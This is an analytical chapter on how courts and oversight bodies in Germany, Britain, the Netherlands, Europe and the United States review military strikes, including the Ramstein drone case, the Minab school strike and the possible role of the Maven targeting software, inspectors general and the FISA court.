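The Khashamir family, whose American suit was dismissed as a political question, also sued Germany. They could do so because the data linking pilots in the United States to drones over Yemen passes through a relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. The earth's curvature prevents a single satellite from making the link. According to Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case note for law students, the Americans told the German defense ministry about the planned station in 2010 and 2011, and the ministry said it had no objections.

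In October 2014 the family asked an administrative court in Cologne to order Germany to stop the United States from using Ramstein for drone strikes in Yemen. They did not seek damages, and they relied on the right to life in the German constitution, which requires the state to protect people from others as well as not to kill them. The case took almost eleven years to resolve, and higher courts reversed the outcome twice.

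The Cologne court dismissed the claim in 2015. It accepted as reasonable the German government's assumption that the United States was helping Yemen's government against al-Qaeda, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021).

In 2019 the appeals court in Münster, Germany, ruled that the lawfulness of US drone strikes in Yemen was "not a political question, but a legal question" (translated in Rešlová, *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*). The judges examined American official statements and United Nations reports. They accepted that Yemen's government had consented and that there was an armed conflict with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. But the United States seemed to regard all groups associated with al-Qaeda as parties to one global war, and the judges doubted that it properly distinguished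 fighters from supporters. They found weighty indications that at least some strikes were unlawful. The German government admitted that it had no reliable information on whether the United States had independently investigated doubtful strikes.

The Münster court ordered the government to satisfy itself that American practice in the family's region complied with international law and, if necessary, to press for compliance. It rejected the claim that the base should be closed to drones. In November 2020, the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig reversed the order. It required a closer connection to Germany than the passage of data through a relay, and it considered the government's talks with Washington sufficient.

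The family then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on July 15, 2025. The judges held that Germany has a general mandate to uphold basic human rights and the core of humanitarian law, even abroad. Nobody can sue to enforce this mandate alone. It becomes a duty to protect particular people, which they can enforce, if two conditions are met:

1. The danger has a sufficient link to the German state, through a specific contribution of some weight by German authorities.
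2. There is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. Violations need not have happened yet, but there must be weighty indications that make them a real fear and more than a possibility.

This was the first case about another state's conduct in which the court held that foreigners living abroad can benefit from this duty. The court leaned towards the family on the first condition. It thought the relay station and Germany's knowledge of its purpose appeared to be enough to give Germany a special responsibility, and it disagreed with the Leipzig court that someone must have made a decision on German soil.

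They lost on the second condition, largely because of how the court reviewed it. Judges must give decisive weight to the German government's view of international law as long as that view is *vertretbar*, or tenable. The United States holds that it may attack anyone who belongs to an armed group by formal membership or by function. The Red Cross's narrower test requires a continuous role in fighting. The Constitutional Court found the American view tenable, as well as the German government's assessment that it was. The number of civilian deaths could not by itself establish a serious risk of systematic violations. Ermert's *Ramstein landmark ruling* cites an American think tank's estimate that the Yemen drone war killed up to 1,800 people, including up to 150 civilians.

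This is close to the reverse of the Israeli approach. Barak kept the content of the law for judges and deferred to commanders on how to apply it. The German court deferred on the law itself, and could do so because it was assessing an ally's conduct through its own government's view of that conduct. *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025), a comment on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, criticized the court for not letting judges fully review the executive's legal opinions, which would have strengthened the court's new duty.

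The court ruled this way because it wanted to keep Germany able to act within alliances, which it regards as a constitutional value, and because international lawyers disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. But a government that needs an ally will rarely find that ally's legal position untenable. The family's supporters at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a Berlin legal group, welcomed the possibility of future cases but thought an application to the European Court of Human Rights unlikely, according to *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* (Jones, 2025).

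The next case came within months. Abdalrahman J., a Palestinian in Gaza whose wife and infant daughter had died in Israeli attacks, challenged German licenses for tank transmissions that a Bavarian firm makes for Israel's Merkava tanks. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint because, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Court Rejects Palestinian's Claim over Weapons Exports*, he had not sufficiently substantiated his claim. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), two ECCHR lawyers who supported him object that the judges accepted the existence of export rules as proof that the rules worked. The lawyers are not neutral, but their objection is fair, since nobody outside the government could see how it had applied the rules to these licenses. In *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), a more detached commentary, the law professors Frau and Brunner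 were surprised that the court again invoked Germany's ability to form alliances, because Israel is not a treaty ally.

### Britain and the Netherlands

British judges faced a similar question earlier. An American drone killed Noor Khan's father in March 2011 when it fired on a meeting of elders in Pakistan. Khan believed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was giving the United States the locations of targets. He asked the courts to declare that a British officer who did this might be guilty of assisting murder. His lawyers had framed the claim as a question of English criminal law, which courts ordinarily decide. In 2014, the Court of Appeal refused to hear it because a ruling in his favor would have amounted to condemning the United States, so the court did not examine what GCHQ had shared.

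British courts, like American ones, have been more willing to hear a case when it involves custody. In 2017, the UK Supreme Court let Abdul-Hakim Belhaj, a Libyan dissident, sue over Britain's alleged part in his abduction and handover to Colonel Gaddafi's government. The British government apologised the following year.

The most prominent British case since then was about parts for the F-35 fighter. In September 2024, the government suspended about 30 export licenses after finding a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. It exempted parts for the international F-35 supply pool, from which Israel also draws, because it feared disrupting the program for its allies. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, sued over the exemption. In June 2025, two High Court judges ruled that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide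 whether to leave a multinational defense program. They declined to rule on treaties that Parliament had not written into British law. The Court of Appeal later refused permission to appeal.

Dutch judges went further on the same aircraft. Three organisations, including Oxfam's Dutch branch, sued to stop deliveries of American-owned F-35 parts from a Dutch warehouse to Israel. In February 2024, an appeals court found a clear risk that the planes would be used in serious violations and ordered the deliveries to stop within seven days. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeals court should have left that assessment to the minister, but it also found that the minister had not assessed the risk properly. It ordered a new decision within six weeks and left the ban in place until then.

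Dutch courts have also been asked to review one of the country's own airstrikes. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s hit an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding neighborhood and killed at least 70 civilians. The public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019, from journalists. Survivors and relatives sued the state in The Hague. While the suit was pending, a commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence and had had little means of checking it. Any small ally that strikes targets from a partner's list faces the same problem, and checking would be no easier if the partner's software had drawn up the list.

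An older Dutch case is more informative about what a court can do. In June 2007, during a battle around Chora in Afghanistan, Dutch forces bombed a walled farmhouse and killed members of the family inside. Survivors sued, and in November 2022 the district court in The Hague ruled the bombing unlawful and the state liable. The state said that the Taliban had been using the building, but it could not give the judges enough concrete information from the time to support this. The court ruled against the state on that basis, without claiming to know better than the soldiers what was in the farmhouse.

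Since *Reynolds*, American courts have made plaintiffs bear the consequences of missing evidence. The Hague court instead expected the party that dropped the bomb to explain its choice of target. The court could do this without being bolder than an American court in judging tactics.

### The European duty to investigate

All these countries except Israel are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court can rule against them. A state owes the rights in the Convention only to people within its jurisdiction, and in 2001 the court held that people killed by NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station were outside the jurisdiction of the states involved. Relatives have had more success with the narrower claim that a state failed to investigate a death properly. Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* explains that the court now treats the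 duty to investigate as "detachable" from the right to life itself, so a state can breach that duty even if the court cannot rule on the killing.

The leading case on air strikes began on September 4, 2009, near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. Taliban fighters had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, ordered American jets to bomb them. The bombs killed many villagers who had come to collect fuel, including Abdul Hanan's two young sons. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein the following April because he had believed, based on an informant's report, that only insurgents were at the tankers.

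In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany's investigation was inadequate and that he had had no effective way to challenge the decision to close it. The court first had to decide whether Germany owed him an investigation. It found that Germany did, because of "special features" of the case. Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its troops for serious crimes, Afghan authorities were legally barred from prosecuting them, and both German law and humanitarian law required Germany to investigate. The court then reviewed whether the investigation had been adequate, prompt and independent, and unanimously found that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to its statement in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021).

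A state that did nothing after a strike like this would probably lose, because it has a duty to investigate. But a prosecutor asks whether one officer committed a crime, which depends on what the officer believed. In Hanan's case, Klein had trusted an informant, and that was enough to end the criminal case. An officer who trusted a program's label would have much the same defense, and the investigation could close without anyone testing the program.

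The relatives could not rely on a damages claim either. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German official liability law does not cover military operations abroad. An Afghan family is therefore in about the same position as a foreign widow facing sovereign immunity in the United States.

The European Court of Human Rights has since become more willing to review attacks themselves. In July 2025, in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, it held that Russia had jurisdiction over people its forces attacked in Ukraine. If later judgments apply this to a single air strike by a European state, relatives could complain about the killing as well as the investigation. The court may not go that far, because this case concerned years of planned attacks in a full-scale invasion of a European country.

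### The complaint over a boat strike

The United States does not belong to any such court and has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. But it is a member of the Organization of American States, whose Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can hear complaints against it under an older declaration of rights. In December 2025, the family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, filed a complaint with the commission, saying that an American strike killed him while he was fishing on September 15, 2025. The administration says the boat carried drugs.

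Unlike the relatives in *Burnley*, the family needs no waiver of immunity or American statute, and the political question doctrine does not apply before the commission. The commission normally requires people to try the domestic courts first but can excuse them when those courts offer no effective remedy, and the family has a good argument, based on the American cases, that American courts offer none. The commission can then consider directly whether the killing was lawful. It cannot compel the United States to produce a target folder or to follow its findings, which are only recommendations, and Washington has long maintained that the declaration does not bind it.

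The commission has ruled on an American use of force before. Relatives of people killed in the 1989 invasion of Panama filed a complaint in 1990, and 28 years later, in 2018, the commission found the United States responsible for violating their rights and recommended compensation. The Carranza family may get a judgment on the strike itself, which few American claimants have ever had, but the commission cannot enforce it.

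### Different outcomes or different procedures?

| Case | Who sued | How closely judges looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted killings (Israel, 2006) | Two human rights groups | Decided the law themselves, deferred on individual strikes | Conditions set, petition rejected |
| Ramstein (Germany, 2014–25) | Relatives of men killed in Yemen | Asked whether the government's legal view was tenable | New duty recognised, claim rejected |
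| Khan (Britain, 2014) | Son of a man killed in Pakistan | Declined to rule | Rejected |
| F-35 parts (Britain, 2025) | Palestinian rights group | Left the choice to ministers | Rejected |
| F-35 parts (Netherlands, 2024–25) | Three organisations | Checked how the minister had assessed the risk | New decision ordered, exports stopped meanwhile |
| Chora (Netherlands, 2022) | Afghan survivors | Required the state to justify its target | State liable |
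| Hanan (Strasbourg, 2021) | Father of two boys killed | Reviewed the investigation, not the strike | No violation |

Claimants abroad get a hearing on the law more often than Americans do, but most of them still lose, usually because the judges defer to the executive at a later stage. The wider record on arms exports is similar. Völkerrechtsblog's *Arms Trade Litigation Before the German Federal Constitutional Court* counts 26 court cases over European arms transfers, of which applicants have won five. Export licenses are also easier to review than strikes, since officials grant them through an administrative process and can withdraw them.

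The hearings had some value. The Israeli conditions bind the army's lawyers even when nobody petitions, and they may have stopped some strikes, though nobody outside the army can count them. The Ramstein ruling gives future claimants a test they might meet, for example in a case about an ally whose legal position no lawyer would defend. But a judgment that sets conditions and then rejects the petition lets a government say that the courts have approved its policy, which is the danger Griffith saw in deferential review.

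The two cases won against the Dutch state suggest that access to a court matters less than which side has to produce the reasons. In both, judges left the military or political assessment to the state but found that it had not properly made or explained that assessment. The Chora judgment is a single trial court decision about a bombing fifteen years earlier. But a state that bombed a warehouse on a program's recommendation, and kept no record of why the program recommended it, would face the same difficulty in The Hague as the Dutch government did over the farmhouse. In a Washington court, the missing record would hurt the widow's case instead of the government's.

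## What do inspectors general, military investigators and oversight boards add?

The Dutch state lost the Chora case because it could not show the judges why its forces had bombed the farmhouse. Military investigators, inspectors general and oversight boards can look for such reasons themselves, without needing a claimant with standing, and most can read secret files. But many work for the officials whose decisions they examine.

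### How the American military investigates its own strikes

After a strike that may have killed civilians, a commander can appoint an officer to investigate. The officer reads the target folder, watches the video and interviews the people who planned and carried out the attack. The officer then reports to the commander, who decides whether to accept the findings and whether to discipline anybody. A military investigation therefore has excellent access, far more than any claimant in the American strike cases obtained, but does badly on the other three tests of independence: appointment, power to start a case and power to enforce.

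The best-known recent example is the strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. An American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because analysts thought it was carrying explosives. The crew then fired a missile that killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". The New York Times then published evidence that Ahmadi had been loading water containers, and a week later the military admitted its mistake.

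The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who had played no part in the operation, reviewed the case. He found no violation of law and blamed the mistake on poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. He left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none, and the defense secretary agreed. The review helped explain the mistake, but the military might not have admitted it without the newspaper's reporting.

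Most allegations get far less attention. During the air war against Islamic State, military staff assessed whether each report of civilian deaths was "credible", meaning more likely than not to be true. The New York Times published 1,311 of these assessments in December 2021, after its reporter Azmat Khan sued to get them. Staff had found 216 reports credible, about one in six. They had visited the site of the strike in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

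A low rate does not prove bad faith, since some reports gave the wrong place or described another country's strike, and the newspaper had obtained fewer than half of the assessments. But staff mostly compared each report with the military's own logs and video, which rarely show who is inside a building. Staff recorded misidentification in 4% of cases, while Khan found it in 17% of the incidents she investigated on the ground. If the Pentagon used such files to estimate how often its targeting software is wrong, the estimate would probably be too low.

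The military has recently had fewer people to do this work. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* recounts that in 2026 a senator asked Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Cooper said his command had not looked into them, although Pentagon policy required it. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports and that only one, of a strike on a school in Minab, matched an American attack. By then the team had shrunk from about ten people to one.

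Families of American soldiers have made similar complaints. An Iranian drone killed six soldiers at a port in Kuwait on March 1, 2026, and the Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths. According to Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), that conclusion conflicts with some sworn statements from soldiers in the Army's report, more than 50 pages of which are entirely blacked out. The families want an outside investigation.

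### The school in Minab

The strike in Minab is the most important test so far of how the military investigates an attack in which AI may have played a part. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children when bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Missiles then hit at least five buildings in the compound and brought down the school. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child.

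The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and given separate entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labeled the building as part of the base. Central Command's staff reportedly used that label to set the strike's coordinates without checking it against newer images. An American analyst had noticed the school about seven years before the strike, but the note went into a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

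The evidence that American forces struck the Iranian school is strong. Missile fragments matched the Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to use, and a preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces were responsible, as NPR confirmed in an interview carried by WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us."

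The part AI played is much less clear, and everything known about it comes from unnamed officials. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that AI was used mainly to find moving or unknown targets. On this account, people made the mistake, and software comparing old and new images might have caught it. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anybody had asked for such a comparison.

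Bloomberg published a different account in September, based on more than two dozen current and former officials. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the site was entered into Maven under its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff relied too heavily on the system because they expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has reportedly since changed the software to recheck for facts that would disqualify a target.

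The two accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that people put a wrong label in a database. No report suggests that AI created it. The accounts differ on whether officers checked less carefully because they saw the data through Maven. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform told staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, people overrode the software's warnings, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a machine too much. People could have both ignored the alerts and trusted Maven too much, for example if the alerts were so general that nobody connected them with this building. An investigator with Maven's logs could probably settle the question.

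The military's investigation has moved slowly since its first few weeks. Staff finished an initial review on March 6. A week later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a higher-level inquiry under a general from outside Central Command (Reuters, 2026). That made the investigation only somewhat more independent, because Cooper ordered the inquiry, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*, and his command had carried out the strike.

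The general's findings reached Central Command in April. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays another CNN report, the command restricted the interviews to a few officers. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed assessment that intelligence analysts almost always make after a notable strike. One source said the assessment could not run alongside the investigation. Another recalled that the agency's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted the president, and that the agency's director then lost his job.

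In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, said that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. It had published nothing by early December, whereas in the Kabul case it admitted its mistake within three weeks.

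Outsiders have published more about the strike than the Pentagon has. Airwars, Amnesty International and a fact-finding mission of the United Nations Human Rights Council have all issued reports on it. On September 17 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission thought American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The mission also said they had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, a claim that does not appear in the other accounts. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, and the mission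 cannot compel anyone to hand over American files.

The legal question is what the officers knew. Just Security argued in March that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of the intent that a war crime normally requires. If senior officials ignored specific warnings, the mission's view becomes easier to defend. A court-martial for dereliction of duty would not require proof of intent, but prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person. That will be hard if one agency mislabeled the building, a second office failed to check the label and a third assumed that the software had checked it.

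### The Pentagon's inspector general

An inspector general is an official who audits and investigates a department from inside it. The president appoints the Defense Department's inspector general with the Senate's approval. Unlike a military investigator, the inspector general can open a case without a commander's order. But target folders contain operational plans and intelligence, and the law lets the secretary of defense stop an inquiry that requires access to either if he judges this necessary for national security. Congress must then be told.

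In January 2022, the office published an evaluation of how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, a military AI program. The evaluation did not cover whether the software labeled buildings correctly.

Its most relevant work is an evaluation dated May 13, 2026. In 2022, after the Kabul strike and press reports of other errors, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and put specialists into the commands that run operations. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, counted more than 160 people doing this work by the end of 2024. The number has since fallen by about 90%.

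The inspector general's staff first judged the plan to be on track, but by mid-2025 they had changed most of their assessments. They finally concluded that the Pentagon had not fully completed any of the plan's eleven objectives by its deadline. The commands had "largely divested" their specialists, and the steering committee had stopped meeting. The evaluators also said that the Pentagon no longer had all the people and capabilities it needed to comply fully with its civilian-harm policy, a policy that Congress requires it to have. Senior officials had asked Hegseth to abolish the center, but they could not do so without Congress because a statute had created it.

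The inspector general had trouble obtaining evidence even for a study of staffing. According to a letter to Hegseth published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), the office of Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, refused to share the steering committee's rules, let the evaluators observe a meeting, or give them access to the software that tracked the plan's progress. Colby also rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, arguing that the Pentagon already complied because the center still had full-time staff. The evaluators answered that the law requires the center to perform tasks, not merely to exist. They were right about the law's wording, but they could only ask Colby to reply again within 30 days.

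The evaluation did establish that the civilian-protection staff had gone before the Iran war started, and because it is an official document, officials cannot dismiss this finding as the view of campaigners. According to Bloomberg's sources, no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory, and nobody can know whether it would have caught the error.

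### Congressional committees

Congress best meets the test of appointment, since the executive cannot dismiss its members. It can also hold hearings, subpoena records and cut budgets. In 2014, for example, the Senate intelligence committee published a summary, over 500 pages long, of its study of the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, which drew on millions of the agency's own documents. CIA staff had improperly searched computers that the committee was using.

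The record on AI is thin. On March 12, 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played in choosing the school. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation. A committee's majority decides whether to issue subpoenas, so the Democrats, who were in the minority, could do little more than send a letter. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, also complained that Congress had not received enough information.

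The committees can most practically apply pressure by restricting funds. Amnesty International USA noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation, two inquiries into strikes in Yemen and the unedited videos of the boat strikes. A House provision would require the Pentagon to give a committee the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, but this would achieve little while officials say the investigation is unfinished.

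Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. That finding was about purchasing, not strikes.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has often tried to protect officials within the executive by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that such limits are mostly unconstitutional. The case was about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed presidents to remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but in March 2025 President Trump removed two of them, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of these grounds. The court had upheld the same protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

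Six justices voted to overrule the old case, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution's text, which vests the executive power in the president. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes him as saying that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the president must control it. He also argued that because voters choose only the president, they cannot hold him responsible for what officials do with his power unless he can dismiss them. In a passage quoted by Texas Standard, Roberts wrote that only removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

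The Constitution requires the president to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Justice Sotomayor, replying for the three dissenters, thought the majority had turned this duty into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress had passed a law on when commissioners may be removed, and the president had broken it.

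The majority's argument is fairly persuasive for officials who make policy, because voters who dislike a decision should know whom to blame. It is weaker for watchdogs such as inspectors general, who set no policy and mainly produce information, some of which voters need to judge the president. If a president can dismiss whoever reports that a strike killed children, voters may never learn enough to hold him accountable. Somebody still has to be able to remove an inspector who leaks secrets or pursues a grudge, but a rule allowing removal for good cause would have allowed that.

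The ruling clearly applies to commissions that make binding decisions within the executive. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now remove the heads of many of them at will. One is the Merit Systems Protection Board, where many civilian government employees can appeal if they lose their jobs after reporting wrongdoing. The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently, voting five to four to let one of its governors stay in office while she fights her removal. The ruling should not affect the Government Accountability Office, because it belongs to Congress.

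Inspectors general never had this kind of protection. A president can remove one for any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without doing either. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She refused to reinstate anybody because the president could have sent the notice and dismissed them again a month later. It is uncertain whether even the notice requirement would survive *Slaughter*. The president's choice to replace the Pentagon's inspector general had worked with his administration, which Just Security's contributor cites as a reason to doubt the office's neutrality. The office still published the critical evaluation of May 2026.

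Congress created the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the September 11 attacks to review counterterrorism programs. In 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the program the next year. The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, and its staff reported on facial recognition at airports in 2025. It would be of little use for reviewing strikes, because the law denies it access to information about covert actions, which have included CIA drone attacks.

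Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Two of the three sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them that May, but an appeals court in Washington suspended his order and later sided with the president. The board's statute gave members fixed terms but did not require the president to have a reason for removing them. *Slaughter* also raises the question of whether Congress could add such a requirement. A board that only writes reports may not exercise executive power, in which case Congress might still be able to protect its members. That argument would no longer apply if Congress gave the board power to order changes in a targeting program.

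### Oversight bodies in Canada, the Netherlands and Britain

Several American allies have permanent bodies that review intelligence agencies, and ministers cannot simply dismiss the reviewers. Canada has the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), the Netherlands has a review committee known by its Dutch initials, CTIVD, and Britain has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge.

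| Body | Who appoints and removes? | What can it see? | Can it start a case? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military investigator | A commander | Nearly everything about the strike | No | Recommend |
| Pentagon inspector general | President, with Senate consent to appointments | Broad in law, less in practice | Yes, unless the secretary stops it | Recommend and publish |
| Congressional committee | Voters and party leaders | What it can extract from agencies | Yes, if the majority agrees | Subpoena, legislate, cut funds |
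| US privacy board | President, with Senate consent to appointments | Counterterrorism programs, but no covert action | Yes | Advise and publish |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Cabinet; removal only for cause | Everything except cabinet secrets | Yes | Recommend and publish |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Cabinet, from parliament's nominations | The services' own files and systems | Yes | Publish; bind the services on complaints |
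| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Britain) | Prime minister; removal normally needs Parliament | Whatever the agencies hold on surveillance | Yes | Inspect, publish, refuse warrants |

In 2022, after a complaint from a digital rights group, the Dutch committee used its binding power to order the country's two intelligence services to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. An order like that could matter for AI, because software that ranks suspects depends on such data.

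Reviews of AI itself are only beginning. NSIRA told ministers in early 2026 that it was examining how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI. Advisers to the British commissioner have worked on how to judge whether using AI on people's private data in surveillance is proportionate.

Most of these bodies can review intelligence work but not the use of force. NSIRA can review how the Canadian military collects intelligence, but air strikes are outside its remit. The CTIVD came closest to reviewing the use of force in 2016, when it examined what Dutch military intelligence had contributed to targeting. That is a useful precedent because when a program nominates a warehouse as a target, its output is intelligence until an officer acts on it, and an intelligence reviewer could examine the program's role up to that point.

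Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee tried to go further. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen who had joined Islamic State in Syria. The committee examined the intelligence on the threat he posed, but the government refused to show it the advice ministers relied on when they approved the strike. The committee reported in 2017 that without those papers it could not say whether the decision had been justified.

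## Could judges approve strikes or targeting systems in advance?

Nearly all reviews of air strikes happen after the strike, as when a British parliamentary committee examined the killing of Reyaad Khan. A judge whose approval was required beforehand could stop a mistaken strike. Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have approved secret surveillance in advance for more than forty years, and most proposals for judicial approval of strikes copy that court.

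### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after investigators found that intelligence agencies were spying on Americans for political reasons. The chief justice chooses its eleven members from among federal trial judges, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Three more judges hear appeals. The president cannot remove any of them, and their orders bind the agencies.

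The court's older task is to rule on government applications for surveillance of particular targets. The judge must find probable cause (reasonable grounds) to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account in question. Normally only the government's lawyers take part, and the target usually never finds out.

Congress has tried to make these one-sided hearings fairer. Since 2024, the government has had to tell the judge about facts it knows that weigh against its application. The court can also appoint outside specialists in privacy, intelligence or technology as advisers (amici curiae), and must normally do so when an application raises a new or significant legal question. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven such appointments in 2024. In a January 2025 case that ODNI later made public, the court appointed an adviser and then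 refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The FBI had not shown probable cause for each facility it wanted to monitor.

The Department of Justice (2026) reported the court's 2025 results to Congress. The table compares the 2024 and 2025 results for applications to conduct electronic surveillance and physical searches. One 2024 application was still pending at the end of that year.

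| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Refused in part | 15 | 15 |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 |

The judges changed or refused 39% of the applications in 2025, which suggests that the court is not the rubber stamp critics have long called it. But a change can be as small as an extra reporting duty or a shorter time limit. The count also depends on whether it includes drafts. The government must submit a draft at least seven days ahead, and it often rewrites or drops a draft that worries the judge. Counting only final applications for electronic surveillance, the court approved all 250.

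No statistic shows how often judges would have refused if they had heard the other side. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four because they had no way of knowing what the FBI had left out.

### One ruling for 350,000 targets

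The court's second task is to approve rules. Section 702 of the surveillance act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification listing the kinds of intelligence they want. They attach rules on whom the agencies may target, how they must protect Americans' information, and how they may search what they have collected. The judges check the rules against the statute and the Constitution. They also consider how well the agencies followed the previous rules, and they can limit or end the collection.

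The two tasks differ enormously in scale. In 2025, the government had an estimated 606 targets under individual orders and 349,823 under Section 702.

The judges do sometimes refuse. In February 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the CIA's and the National Security Agency's rules did not spell out the stricter standard that the act sets for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them seven weeks later. The court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) approved the rules for terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign governments.

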